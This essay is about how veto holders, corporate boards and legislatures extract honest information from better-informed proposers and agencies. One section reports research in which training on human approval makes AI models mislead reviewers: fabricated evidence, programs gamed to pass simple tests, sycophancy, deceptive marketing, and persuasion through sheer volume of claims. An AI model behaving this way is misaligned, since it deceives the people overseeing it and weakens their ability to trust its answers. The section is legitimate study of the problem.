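| 0.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

She approves all 30 good proposals in every row, so in this model a higher bar never makes her refuse a good one. In practice no test is perfect. If the best available test passes all 30 good proposals and 10 of the bad ones, a proposal that passes is 75% likely to be good. With a bar of 0.75 she then makes 90 right decisions, but with a bar of 0.8 she refuses everything and makes only 70. To set the bar well, she needs to know how good the best test could be, and the proposer probably knows that better than she does.

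She may also be unable to keep her word. Suppose she announces a bar of 0.8, and he brings her a proposal that has passed a test where only 60% of passing proposals are good. She would be right with probability 0.4 if she refused it, as she promised, and 0.6 if she approved it, so she does better to break her promise. Her threat could push him to design a better test, but if he expects her to give in, he has no reason to run one. The policy maker in the previous section who promised to refuse half of all aggressive policies had the same problem.

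A veto holder who sees many proposals from the same people may find it worth losing a few good ones for the sake of her reputation, but a director who votes on one merger has no such reason to do so. The director could instead leave the decision to someone who minds bad approvals more than she does. Robertson models a judge for whom the loss from a wrongful conviction outweighs the gain from a just verdict, which in effect gives her a higher bar. Even if the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, the prosecutor still gains from persuasion, so long as he doesn't underestimate how averse she is. In the example above, a proposer who designs his test for a bar of 0.5 but faces a veto holder whose bar is 0.8 gets nothing approved.

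### Keeping him guessing

The proposer's uncertainty about her bar can work in her favour. Suppose her real bar is 0.5 but he thinks it might be 0.8. Out of 100 proposals, a test designed for 0.5 gets him 60 approvals if her bar is low and none if it is high. A test designed for 0.8 gets him 37.5 either way. He chooses the stricter test if he thinks the chance of a high bar is above 37.5%, and she then makes 92.5 right decisions without having promised anything.

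Having her own information about the proposals also helps her, even if it is very weak. Suppose she has a private clue, unrelated to the proposer's test, that is right 60% of the time. Without a test, the clue wouldn't change her decision, because even a favourable one raises her belief only from 0.3 to about 0.39, and she would still refuse. But a pass on his original test raises her belief to exactly 0.5, the minimum she needs to approve, so an unfavourable clue would then make her refuse. To be sure of her approval, he has to make the test strict enough that a pass raises her belief to 0.6. He then gets 50 approvals instead of 60, and she makes 80 right decisions instead of 70.

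This works only if the proposer knows that the veto holder has the clue when he designs the test. A veto holder with her own sources should therefore let him know that she has them, but not what they have told her.

### Choosing the test herself

The veto holder gains more if she decides what to test. If her test passes 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, then out of 30 good and 70 bad proposals, 27 good and 7 bad ones pass. She makes 90 right decisions out of 100, compared with 70 under the proposer's test.

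A veto holder who doesn't know enough to design a test can still ask how often a bad proposal would pass the test she is shown. In the original example, a bad proposal passes three times in seven, or about 43% of the time. If 30% of all proposals are good and she wants passing proposals to be 80% likely to be good, she should accept a rate of at most about 11%. The proposer may not want to tell her the rate, but an outside expert can often estimate it from the test's design without knowing anything about this particular proposal.

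She also needs to know which tests he ran. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds if he can hide what he found, as long as she knows which test he chose and can verify whatever he shows her. She can then read his silence as bad news. If she doesn't know which tests he ran, he can run several and show her only the most favorable result. If a worthless test passes proposals at random half the time, about 97% of proposals will pass at least once in five attempts.

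Medicine deals with this by making researchers commit early. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and that companies must submit the design of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. The Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that a prosecutor violates due process by withholding material evidence favourable to the accused. That rule covers only evidence the prosecutor has, so it doesn't require him to order a forensic test that might have cleared the defendant.

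Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating gets the proposer a better result than designing the test and reporting it honestly. So if 30% of proposals are good and the veto holder approves only those at least 50% likely to be good, he can get at most 60% approved, provided she draws the right conclusions from everything she sees. Kamenica's (2019) review limits this research to decision-makers who understand how the information came about and react to it rationally. A proposer could do better against people who don't.

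### Models trained on approval

A misleading test can arise without anyone designing it. Developers train many AI language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. If raters overlook some kinds of error, training can favour answers with those errors.

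Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, 30 are obviously wrong and 10 are subtly wrong, and a reviewer catches only the obvious errors. She approves 70 answers and catches 75% of the errors. If training turns 20 of the obvious errors into subtle ones, she approves 90 answers and catches 25% of the errors, even though the model is no more accurate and she checks just as carefully.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a drop of this kind after training small models to answer questions about long texts and to write short programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. On the texts, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35% in one version of the training and from 53% to 30% in the other. On programs, it fell from 70% to 52%.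 Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

The trained models made up more convincing evidence, picked quotations that supported the wrong answer and wrote programs that were harder to read. In the programming task, training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests. The trained models' wrong programs could still pass all the tests that reviewers later wrote.

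Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original study is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary training run would lower a reviewer's catch rate, though Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

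There is other evidence that training for approval changes what models say. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs. Training on a model of such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering to be reliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which preference data leads to this kind of drift.

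El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when they told the models to stay truthful. Simulated customers and voters may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, so the percentages may not carry over to people.

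*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that as a model was trained to persuade, the claims it made up became easier to identify, but the model itself got worse at recognising them. Some of the fabrication therefore did not seem deliberate. If a veto holder asks such a model whether it is sure of a claim, the model may say yes because it cannot tell that the claim is false.

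The proposer's tone doesn't help the veto holder much either. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that readers preferred deceptive answers more often when the answers sounded committed. Training models on people's preferences made them sound more committed to deceptive answers, but changed little about how strongly they reported believing those answers.

### Persuasion by volume

AI systems can also argue a case better than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes.

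| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 14 |

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

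The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Persuaders who made a larger share of false claims seemed hardly less honest to people, with a correlation of only 0.05.

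A veto holder makes a mistake if she grows more confident with every supporting fact in a proposal. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a fact should raise her confidence only if the proposer would have been less likely to produce it for a bad proposal. If an AI system can assemble 37 claims for either side of a question, she learns very little when it assembles them for one side. Asking it for the strongest claims against its own proposal might be more useful, though she would have to check those too.

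The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, not veto holders, and they faced no consequences if they were wrong. A board with lawyers and a week to think might be harder to move. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a veto holder usually decides soon after she hears the case, and she cannot undo a merger if she later changes her mind.

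The veto holder could limit how long the case for a proposal may be, and read it at her own pace. The experiment gives some support for this, but it both slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, so we can't tell which change mattered. It also measured how far people's views moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. A limit would weaken the case for good proposals as well as bad ones, unless the proposer used the remaining space for evidence that a bad proposal could not match.

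## How company boards get managers to share what they know

Outside directors, board members who do not work for the company, judge executives' proposals mainly on material the executives supply. Many have full-time jobs elsewhere, and they meet only a few times a year. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) cites a 2004 survey of 204 Chinese companies in which the average board met 7.4 times a year and considered 3.6 proposals at each meeting. Company chairmen put 88% of the proposals on the agenda, and managers, large shareholders and other insiders proposed the rest.

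A board has an advantage over the listeners in the models so far, because it works with the same executives for years. It can question them, ask for more papers and dismiss them. These powers affect how much the executives tell the board, and sometimes lead them to tell it less.

### The sale of Trans Union

The court's opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes how little of a company's information can reach its board. In July 1980, Trans Union's directors received a five-year forecast that listed four uses for the company's spare cash, none of which was selling the company. By September, Van Gorkom, who was nearing compulsory retirement at 65, had settled on a sale at $55 a share. He had asked the company's controller whether a buyer who paid that price mostly with borrowed money could repay the loan within five years from Trans Union's cash flow and the sale of weaker divisions. The calculation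 helped show what a buyer could afford, but it didn't establish what the company was worth. He then took the price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, who accepted it and wanted the board's answer within three days.

On Saturday 20 September, Van Gorkom told his senior managers about the offer at eleven and the directors at noon. Every manager except the two who already knew about it opposed it. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, thought the price was too low and objected to terms that would discourage rival bidders. His department had just done a study that put the shares at $55 to $65 in a leveraged buyout, a purchase financed mainly by debt. Van Gorkom had not seen the study and did not ask Romans to share it with the board. Van Gorkom spoke to the directors for twenty minutes, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. He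 did not tell the directors that he had proposed the $55 price himself, or how he had arrived at it.

Trans Union's directors were experienced and knew the company's finances well. Four of the five outsiders ran companies, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. The $55 offer was about 48% above Friday's closing price of $37.25, but a director can't tell from a large premium whether another buyer would pay more. The directors would have learned more about the price by asking who had suggested $55, and on what basis, than from anything in the presentation, unless Van Gorkom was willing to lie.

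The court also held that the directors had failed to disclose all the material facts to the shareholders, who had to approve the merger next. A poorly informed board has little information to give shareholders. According to *Proceduralism*, the ruling was the first of three decisions within eighteen months that weakened the business judgment rule, the presumption by which Delaware courts had protected directors' decisions.

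### When a stricter board hears less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that shareholders may do better with a board that is friendly to the chief executive than with more independent directors, who are readier to overrule him. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it uses the same information for both. He wants its advice, but whatever he tells it also helps it to overrule him, so he may tell a friendlier board more.

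In the model, which Adams and Ferreira set out in a 2005 working paper, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be, on a scale *I* from 0 to 1. When a decision comes up, the chief executive learns which set of projects is relevant. With probability *c* only he learns this, and he can tell the board or keep quiet. Otherwise the board learns it too. If the board knows the relevant set, it can work out which project in it is best for shareholders; if not, it learns nothing about which project is best. The best project is represented by a number ε, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

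Next, the board decides how closely to monitor, which sets its probability π of taking over the decision. Monitoring costs the board π²/(2*I*), where *I* is its independence, so a more independent board can monitor at lower cost. If the board takes over, it picks the project. Otherwise, the chief executive picks one after hearing the board's advice. A project *y* costs shareholders (*y* − ε)², so their ideal project is ε. The chief executive's ideal is ε − *g*, where *g* is his bias. He also gains *b* if he keeps control, because he enjoys authority or because losing it would hurt his reputation.

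The board's advice is cheap talk, and the chief executive is now the listener, so he learns only roughly where ε lies. The average squared error that remains in his estimate is σ², which would be 1/12 with no advice.

An informed board that takes over avoids a loss of σ² + *g*², so it monitors with probability π = *I*(σ² + *g*²). An uninformed board can only guess that ε is 1/2. It gains just *g*² from taking over, by removing his bias, so it monitors with probability *Ig*². Telling the board what he knows therefore raises his chance of losing control by *I*σ². He tells it only if

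1/12 − σ² + *I*σ²(σ² − *b*) ≥ 0.

The benefit of better advice is 1/12 − σ². The remaining term is the extra chance of losing control multiplied by (σ² − *b*), where σ² is the manager's gain when a well-informed board makes the choice and *b* is what control is worth to him.

Suppose *g* is 0.2 and *b* is 1, which makes σ² about 0.061. A fully independent board takes control of 10% of decisions if the manager informs it and 4% if he doesn't. Informing it raises his payoff by 0.0225 through better advice but lowers it by about 0.057 through the added risk of losing control, so he keeps quiet. He will share information only if *I* is about 0.39 or less. At 0.39, even an informed board takes control of only 4% of decisions.

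With the friendlier board, shareholders lose 0.097 on average. With a fully independent board, they lose 0.091 if the board finds out for itself what the manager knows and 0.122 if it does not. The friendlier board is better for shareholders if only the manager has the information in more than about 20% of decisions.

If directors have good sources of their own, then, shareholders should want a fully independent board. The best choice also depends on how much the chief executive values control. If he alone has the information in a quarter of decisions, and *g* is still 0.2, the model gives:

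| Value of control to him, *b* | Best board for shareholders | Does he tell it what he knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | Fully independent | Yes |
| 0.43 to 1.63 | Less independent as *b* rises | Yes |
| Above 1.63 | Fully independent | No |

In the bottom row, the chief executive would talk only to a board so friendly that shareholders do better to go without his information. They could also split the two roles between two boards, as German companies do with a management board and a supervisory board. If the management board advises and doesn't pass on what it hears, the chief executive can speak freely to it. With the numbers used for the table, shareholders do better with two boards than with one friendly board once *b* exceeds about 0.55.

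A board that knew its chief executive was hiding something could punish him for it. Adams and Ferreira assume that a contract penalising silence would not be worthwhile, because directors often don't know what information they need and the chief executive may sometimes have none. This argument is weaker where directors can name the document they want. The board in their model also has more than a veto, since it chooses the project itself when it takes control. A board that can only refuse is less of a threat to the chief executive's control, so he may have less reason to withhold information from it.

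They also assume that shareholders choose the board, while admitting that shareholders may have little say in practice. A chief executive who influences appointments may want friendly directors for his own sake, so an observer cannot tell whether a board is friendly because that helps shareholders or because it helps him. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that the same forces shape who sits on a board and what it does, and that many studies therefore describe both at once.

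Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards, but their practical advice is still useful. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, American law and stock exchange rules gave independent directors a larger role. In the model, this helps shareholders reliably only if the directors also get better access to information. The legal requirement that executives certify the accounts probably helps by narrowing the gap between what they and the board know.

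### Eleven companies' minutes

Board meetings are private, so most research infers what boards do from public events such as the departure of a chief executive. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) instead uses the complete, uncensored minutes of eleven Israeli companies. The state owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 issues in total. For each issue, Schwartz-Ziv coded whether the board made a decision or only heard an update, how many options it saw, whether it followed the chief executive's proposal, and whether it asked for more information or took an initiative.

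| What the boards did | 2011 working paper, abstract |
|---|---|
| Saw only one option | 99% of issues |
| Disagreed with the chief executive | 3.3% of the time |
| Asked for further information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Took an initiative | 8.1% of issues |
| Took at least one of the last three steps | 63% of meetings |

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's published 2013 version reports a 2.5% rate of disagreement with the chief executive. The body of the working paper also gives 2.5%, and gives 3.3% for votes on which the directors were not unanimous, so the two figures were probably mixed up in its abstract. Boards voted fully against management in 0.9% of decisions and partly against it in another 1.5%. Full and partial votes against management together made up 1% of decisions on business issues and 4.5% of those on personnel and benefits.

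Some important choices never came to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about his negotiations, chose the new partner himself and told the directors afterwards. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

Approvals that look the same in the statistics could also follow very different discussions. Two boards considered costly early-retirement plans. One asked how the cost of new employees compared with the cost of current ones. The chief executive gave a single total without explaining his assumptions, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other board received a detailed breakdown of the costs but still asked which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire from. It approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting the answers.

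Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards are "active monitors", which mostly supervise management but sometimes shape decisions themselves. The 63% figure, however, may be due in large part to the number of issues on each agenda. The average meeting dealt with about six issues, and boards took one of the three steps on 19.2% of all issues. If those issues had been scattered at random, about 73% of meetings would have included at least one. Some of the steps were also small. Changing a few details of a lease counted as a minor initiative, and boards were most active on audit, purchasing and personnel matters. The low rate of disagreement does not settle how active boards are, because a chief executive may bring only proposals he expects the board to like.

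Minutes also leave out what directors and executives agree before a meeting, and they seldom show whether the board received the information it asked for. They cannot show what a chief executive never mentioned, which a test of the friendly-board model would need. The study did not measure whether the approved proposals turned out well. Its sample is eleven companies in one small country, where ministers appointed the directors, who mostly earned $185 to $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But they note that interview studies of large public corporations describe similar deference, so they think the pattern is not specific to state companies.

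### Directors who dissent in public

Since 2004, China has required listed companies to publish how their independent directors vote. Jiang and colleagues used these records to find 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. They estimate that this happened at about 0.6% of board meetings. In 597 of these cases only one director dissented, and the proposal rarely failed.

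To find out who dissents, one study of Chinese boards compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so neither the proposal nor the company could explain the difference. Younger directors and those with better reputations dissented more. Chinese rules allow directors only two three-year terms, and those in their first dissented less than colleagues in their second, probably because they still needed management's support to be reappointed. The comparison covers only proposals that split the board, so it doesn't show how many bad proposals passed without dissent.

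Dissent seldom stopped a proposal. But when a director dissented, media coverage of the company rose to more than four times its usual level, and its share price fell by an average of 2.6% around the event. Banks reduced credit and regulators took more enforcement action. A dissenting director therefore passes information to people outside the boardroom who can act on it. Knowing this may give executives a reason to answer her questions before the vote.

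Directors may need some pressure to vote against management. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a study of Chinese companies, reports that directors were more likely to do so after a regulator had penalised someone in their board network for negligence. The effect lasted, and it was stronger when the director and the penalised person shared a profession or gender.

Evidence is mixed on whether directors are rewarded for challenging managers. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. But *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that vigilant directors in China tended to lose directorships, even though investors valued their monitoring. It suggests that companies may prefer lax directors, who are easier for managers to control. If so, directors who want more board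 seats have a reason not to press managers too hard.

### Getting more out of management

Che and colleagues' work on pandering gives directors a reason to ask which alternatives the executives rejected. At Trans Union, asking this could have brought up the managers' own idea of a leveraged buyout, which Van Gorkom had vetoed two weeks earlier as a potential conflict of interest. The directors could then have asked about the figures behind it.

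Seeing alternatives doesn't help directors who are unwilling to choose. Some directors in the Israeli companies asked for options but usually wanted to know which one management preferred. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, and the choice would dramatically change the company's results. The directors refused and told the disputing parties to agree on one set. They decided only after the dispute had gone on for months.

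A board can also talk directly to the staff who produce the figures. One Israeli chief executive stopped reporting operational indicators to his board when they deteriorated. If the board had received them directly from the operations staff, it would not have depended on him to send them. In the friendly-board model, direct access lowers *c*, the chance that only the chief executive knows. His decision to talk depends on the board's independence and the value he puts on control, but not on *c*, so the board's extra sources don't make him share less. A real chief executive might take direct access as a sign of distrust and become more guarded. Arranging regular access before anyone suspects a problem may make this less likely.

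Staff may not speak freely in front of the chief executive, who decides their careers, and directors may not either. Israeli law keeps the chief executives of state companies off their boards, but those in the study attended virtually every board meeting. Two boards in the study thought that the annual budget needed large cuts. One insisted, and the chief executive had to prepare a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive told the directors that their intervention verged on a vote of no confidence in him, and they approved his original budget. If they had met without him first, they could have decided whether they were willing to risk that conflict before he raised it.

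## How legislatures set conditions on expert agencies in advance

Directors oversee one company and can question its executives in person, but a legislature oversees dozens of agencies, and its members will never read most of what those agencies decide. American federal agencies issued over 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, or about ten a day, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Congress could not study them all even if its members understood the chemistry, medicine and engineering involved. Legislatures therefore exert much of their control in advance, by deciding what an agency may do, what it must publish and who can object.

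### Niskanen's bureau

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that a government bureau usually has the advantage over the legislature that funds it. In his model, the bureau seeks the largest budget it can get and offers a fixed amount of work for a fixed sum. Only the bureau knows what the work costs. The legislature accepts any offer that leaves it at least as well off as it would be without the service.

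Suppose *Q* thousand safety inspections are worth 20*Q* − *Q*² million dollars to the legislature, and each thousand costs $12 million. The legislature would do best with 4,000 inspections, which are worth $64 million and cost $48 million. But the bureau offers 8,000 for $96 million. They are worth exactly that much to the legislature, so it gains nothing by refusing, and the bureau becomes twice the size the legislature would have chosen. The proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who knows exactly what the veto holder will accept, exploits her in the same way.

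Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, trace the worry about delegation to Max Weber, who thought officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. If he was right, a legislature that delegates a decision gives up control of it. Lupia and McCubbins object that pessimists assume legislators cannot learn what agencies know, while optimists assume they do. Legislators can investigate for themselves, but that takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. They can also ask the agency, which may hide things, or an informed outsider, who may mislead them for his own reasons.

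### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress picks some of an agency's activities and looks for violations through audits, hearings and visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and ways to complain to the agency, the courts or Congress itself, and steps in when somebody complains. The paper was a reply to critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it seldom inspected agencies.

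McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators would prefer alarms to patrols. With alarms, other people do most of the monitoring and legislators get credit for fixing voters' grievances, whereas on patrol they may spend weeks examining conduct that bothers nobody. On this view, an inactive Congress may be satisfied with what its agencies are doing.

Later exploratory evidence in *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) suggests that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly changes what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed for it. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) add that committees often respond to alarms to look good to interest groups and constituents. That gives legislators a reason to answer complaints, but they may answer the best-organised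 complainants first.

### When a complaint is worth believing

A complainant may have an interest in lying. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a legislature must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing the proposal's effects. An informed outsider tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse than the status quo. With some probability, a third party then reveals the truth, and if the outsider lied, he is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate before it decides.

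Lupia and McCubbins find four things that help the legislature learn: a penalty for lying, a chance that somebody will check the claim, an outsider who wants what the legislature wants, and action that takes time, effort or money by somebody who knows the facts. Except in extreme cases, none of them is essential or enough on its own. Without any of them, the legislature learns nothing from a complaint.

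The more likely a lie is to be exposed, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it. In an invented example, an industry group would save $10 million if the legislature rejected a good rule, so it is tempted to claim that the rule is bad. If there is a 20% chance that somebody exposes the lie in time, lying brings the group $8 million on average, and it pays the penalty one time in five, so only a penalty above $40 million deters it. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the penalty must exceed $10 million, and at 80% it must exceed $2.5 million. Exposure also lets the legislature make the right decision when the group does lie.

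Even a weaker penalty helps the legislature judge whether to believe a group. With a $20 million penalty and a 20% chance of exposure, lying pays only if the group stands to save more than $5 million. The legislature can therefore believe a group with little at stake and should be more careful with one that has a lot.

A lobbying group that misleads a member of Congress may never get another meeting, because members have little time and thousands of groups compete for it. This threat matters less to a group that is fighting over one very valuable rule and expects no further business with Congress.

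Choosing complainants who share the legislature's aims works if the legislature judges the complainants' aims correctly, but Lupia and McCubbins warn that people can be misled by those they trust. If the legislature knows that a group opposes its aims, it learns nothing from the group's word, even when the group is telling the truth.

If an agency spends a year writing a rule, it presumably expects the rule to make a big difference, but the legislature can't tell from the time spent whether the change will be for the better.

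Often the best a legislature can do is let opposing groups check each other. A trade association will hesitate to invent a cost if an environmental group can expose the lie. Lupia and McCubbins expect this to work best on issues that matter to many informed interests. They support their argument with examples from American law but do not measure how often complaints from outside groups mislead Congress. Their model also assumes that the outsider always knows what the proposal would do, while real complainants may be mistaken.

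### Harms that set off no alarm

Some harms draw no complaints. A rule that costs 100 million households $3 each costs them $300 million in total, but no household will hire a lawyer over $3. Ten firms that gain $20 million each from the same rule will defend it energetically.

Some people don't know that an agency has harmed them. A worker who falls ill 30 years after inhaling a chemical may never link the illness to a weak exposure limit. Patients who would have recovered with a drug that an agency wrongly refused don't know which drug they missed. Future generations cannot complain, and children rarely do. When an agency and the firms it regulates quietly agree to relax inspections, everyone who knows about it benefits. Secret programmes, such as surveillance, may have no informed outsiders.

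Legislatures partly decide who can challenge an agency's actions. Americans who want to challenge an agency in court generally have to show harm to their own interests, not just a concern for the general welfare. Congress has loosened this requirement in environmental law, so people can sue over harm to endangered species. Some agencies have paid for lawyers to represent consumers.

Congress can also make alarms harder to raise. In December 2026, President Trump signed a law that limits when and how opponents can challenge energy and infrastructure projects in court. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that supporters expect cheaper electricity, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed the law. Some of the lawsuits it prevents would presumably have been mere obstruction. But if complaints about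 these projects fall, Congress cannot conclude that the projects have improved.

### Procedure as control

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that a legislature can control an agency by setting the steps it must follow, without knowing which policy would be best. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency must announce that it plans to make a rule and invite comments on its draft. Affected groups find out early and can complain to members of Congress, who can put pressure on the agency before the rule is final. The agency therefore cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has supporters.

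McCubbins, Noll and Weingast also described how a legislature can "stack the deck" by writing procedures that favour the groups it wants to help. One way is to decide who has to prove what. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put more of the work on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to propose testing requirements before it could write a rule regulating a chemical. By making these choices, Congress decided which mistakes would be more common without having to judge any particular drug or chemical.

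Lupia and McCubbins point out that when extra steps make it harder for an agency to act, the legislature has more reason to think that any proposal it receives would make a big change. This helps a legislature that can tell big improvements from big mistakes. If the agency already shares the legislature's aims, though, the extra steps may only prevent good rules.

Hall and Miler (2008) note that procedures may reduce the need for legislators to intervene in agency decisions but do not remove it, and that some procedures work only because legislators occasionally intervene. An agency has little reason to worry about complaints if it has never seen Congress act on one.

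### How much discretion to grant

A legislature can also limit what the agency may decide. In the budget example, where the need lies between 0 and 1, it can directly impose the cap of 1 − *b* that the right default produced. The agency hits this cap whenever the need is above 1 − 2*b*. The average need in those cases is 1 − *b*, so no other cap does better. The legislature's expected loss is then *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

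| Agency's bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

At a bias of 0.5, the legislature does just as well by fixing the budget at 0.5, so it gains nothing from granting discretion. If the need could be anywhere from 0 to 2 instead, the best cap would be 2 − *b*, which leaves the agency a larger share of the range. A legislature should therefore grant agencies less discretion when it disagrees with them and more when it knows little about the subject.

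Real legislatures seem to behave this way. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran (1999) compared Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it, because Congress can either work out a policy's details in committee or leave them to an agency. In their study of major American laws since the Second World War, Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president was from the other party, and more on technical subjects.

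John Huber and Charles Shipan (2002) studied health laws in American states and labour laws in parliamentary democracies, using the length of a law as a measure of its detail. Legislatures tended to write longer laws when they had both reason to distrust the executive and the capacity to write them. Length is a crude measure, since a long law may hand over many powers. A legislature that writes detailed limits without knowing the subject may forbid the best policy along with the bad ones.

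### How often legislatures say no

Congress can still refuse a finished rule. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision without sending the cancellation to the president, so a disapproval under the Congressional Review Act needs either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) describes the rest of the procedure. The Act fixes the text of the resolution, which disapproves the whole rule, and the Senate cannot amend it. Thirty senators can force it out of committee after 20 days, and a simple majority can pass it after at most ten hours of debate.

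Congress had struck down 43 rules by 1 October 2026, one more than at the end of 2025. That is fewer than one in 2,500 of the rules issued, even counting only those issued through March 2025. Presidents rarely want to cancel the work of their own agencies. They have vetoed 17 disapprovals, 11 of them by Joe Biden in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Senate Democrats lost a vote in June 2026 to block a Trump administration rule on immigration appeals, as Bublé (2026) reported in *Senate Rejects Bid To Block Fast-Track Immigration Appeals*.

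The count leaves out rules that agencies changed or hurried because of the Act. A new Congress can review rules issued in roughly the last 60 working days of the old one. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) describes how the Biden administration finished its most important rules before that period began in August 2024. Excluding rules forced by court settlements, agencies issued over 100 major rules during the period, and Congress struck down two. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the analysis, ran the White House office that managed the timing, so he has a reason to call the timing a success.

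A refusal under the Act also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Five of the rules that Congress struck down in 2025 existed because campaigners had won lawsuits requiring agencies to issue them by a deadline. Those agencies now have less power to write similar rules than if nobody had sued.

Congress has meanwhile used the Congressional Review Act to reject a wider range of agency actions. In 2025 it cancelled three federal permissions for California to set its own vehicle standards, although both its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that the permissions were not rules. That same year it relied on GAO to treat six land-use plans as rules, one of them from 2022. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the use of the Act on California's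 permissions (Goldberg, 2026, *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*).

In December the Senate voted 52–46 to revoke another California rule, which requires ships in port to plug into electric power or capture their exhaust, and sent the decision to the president. According to Stone (2026), *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*, Republicans argued that the technology for capturing exhaust isn't advanced enough, and supporters of the rule disagreed. Senators did not have to settle that dispute before voting.

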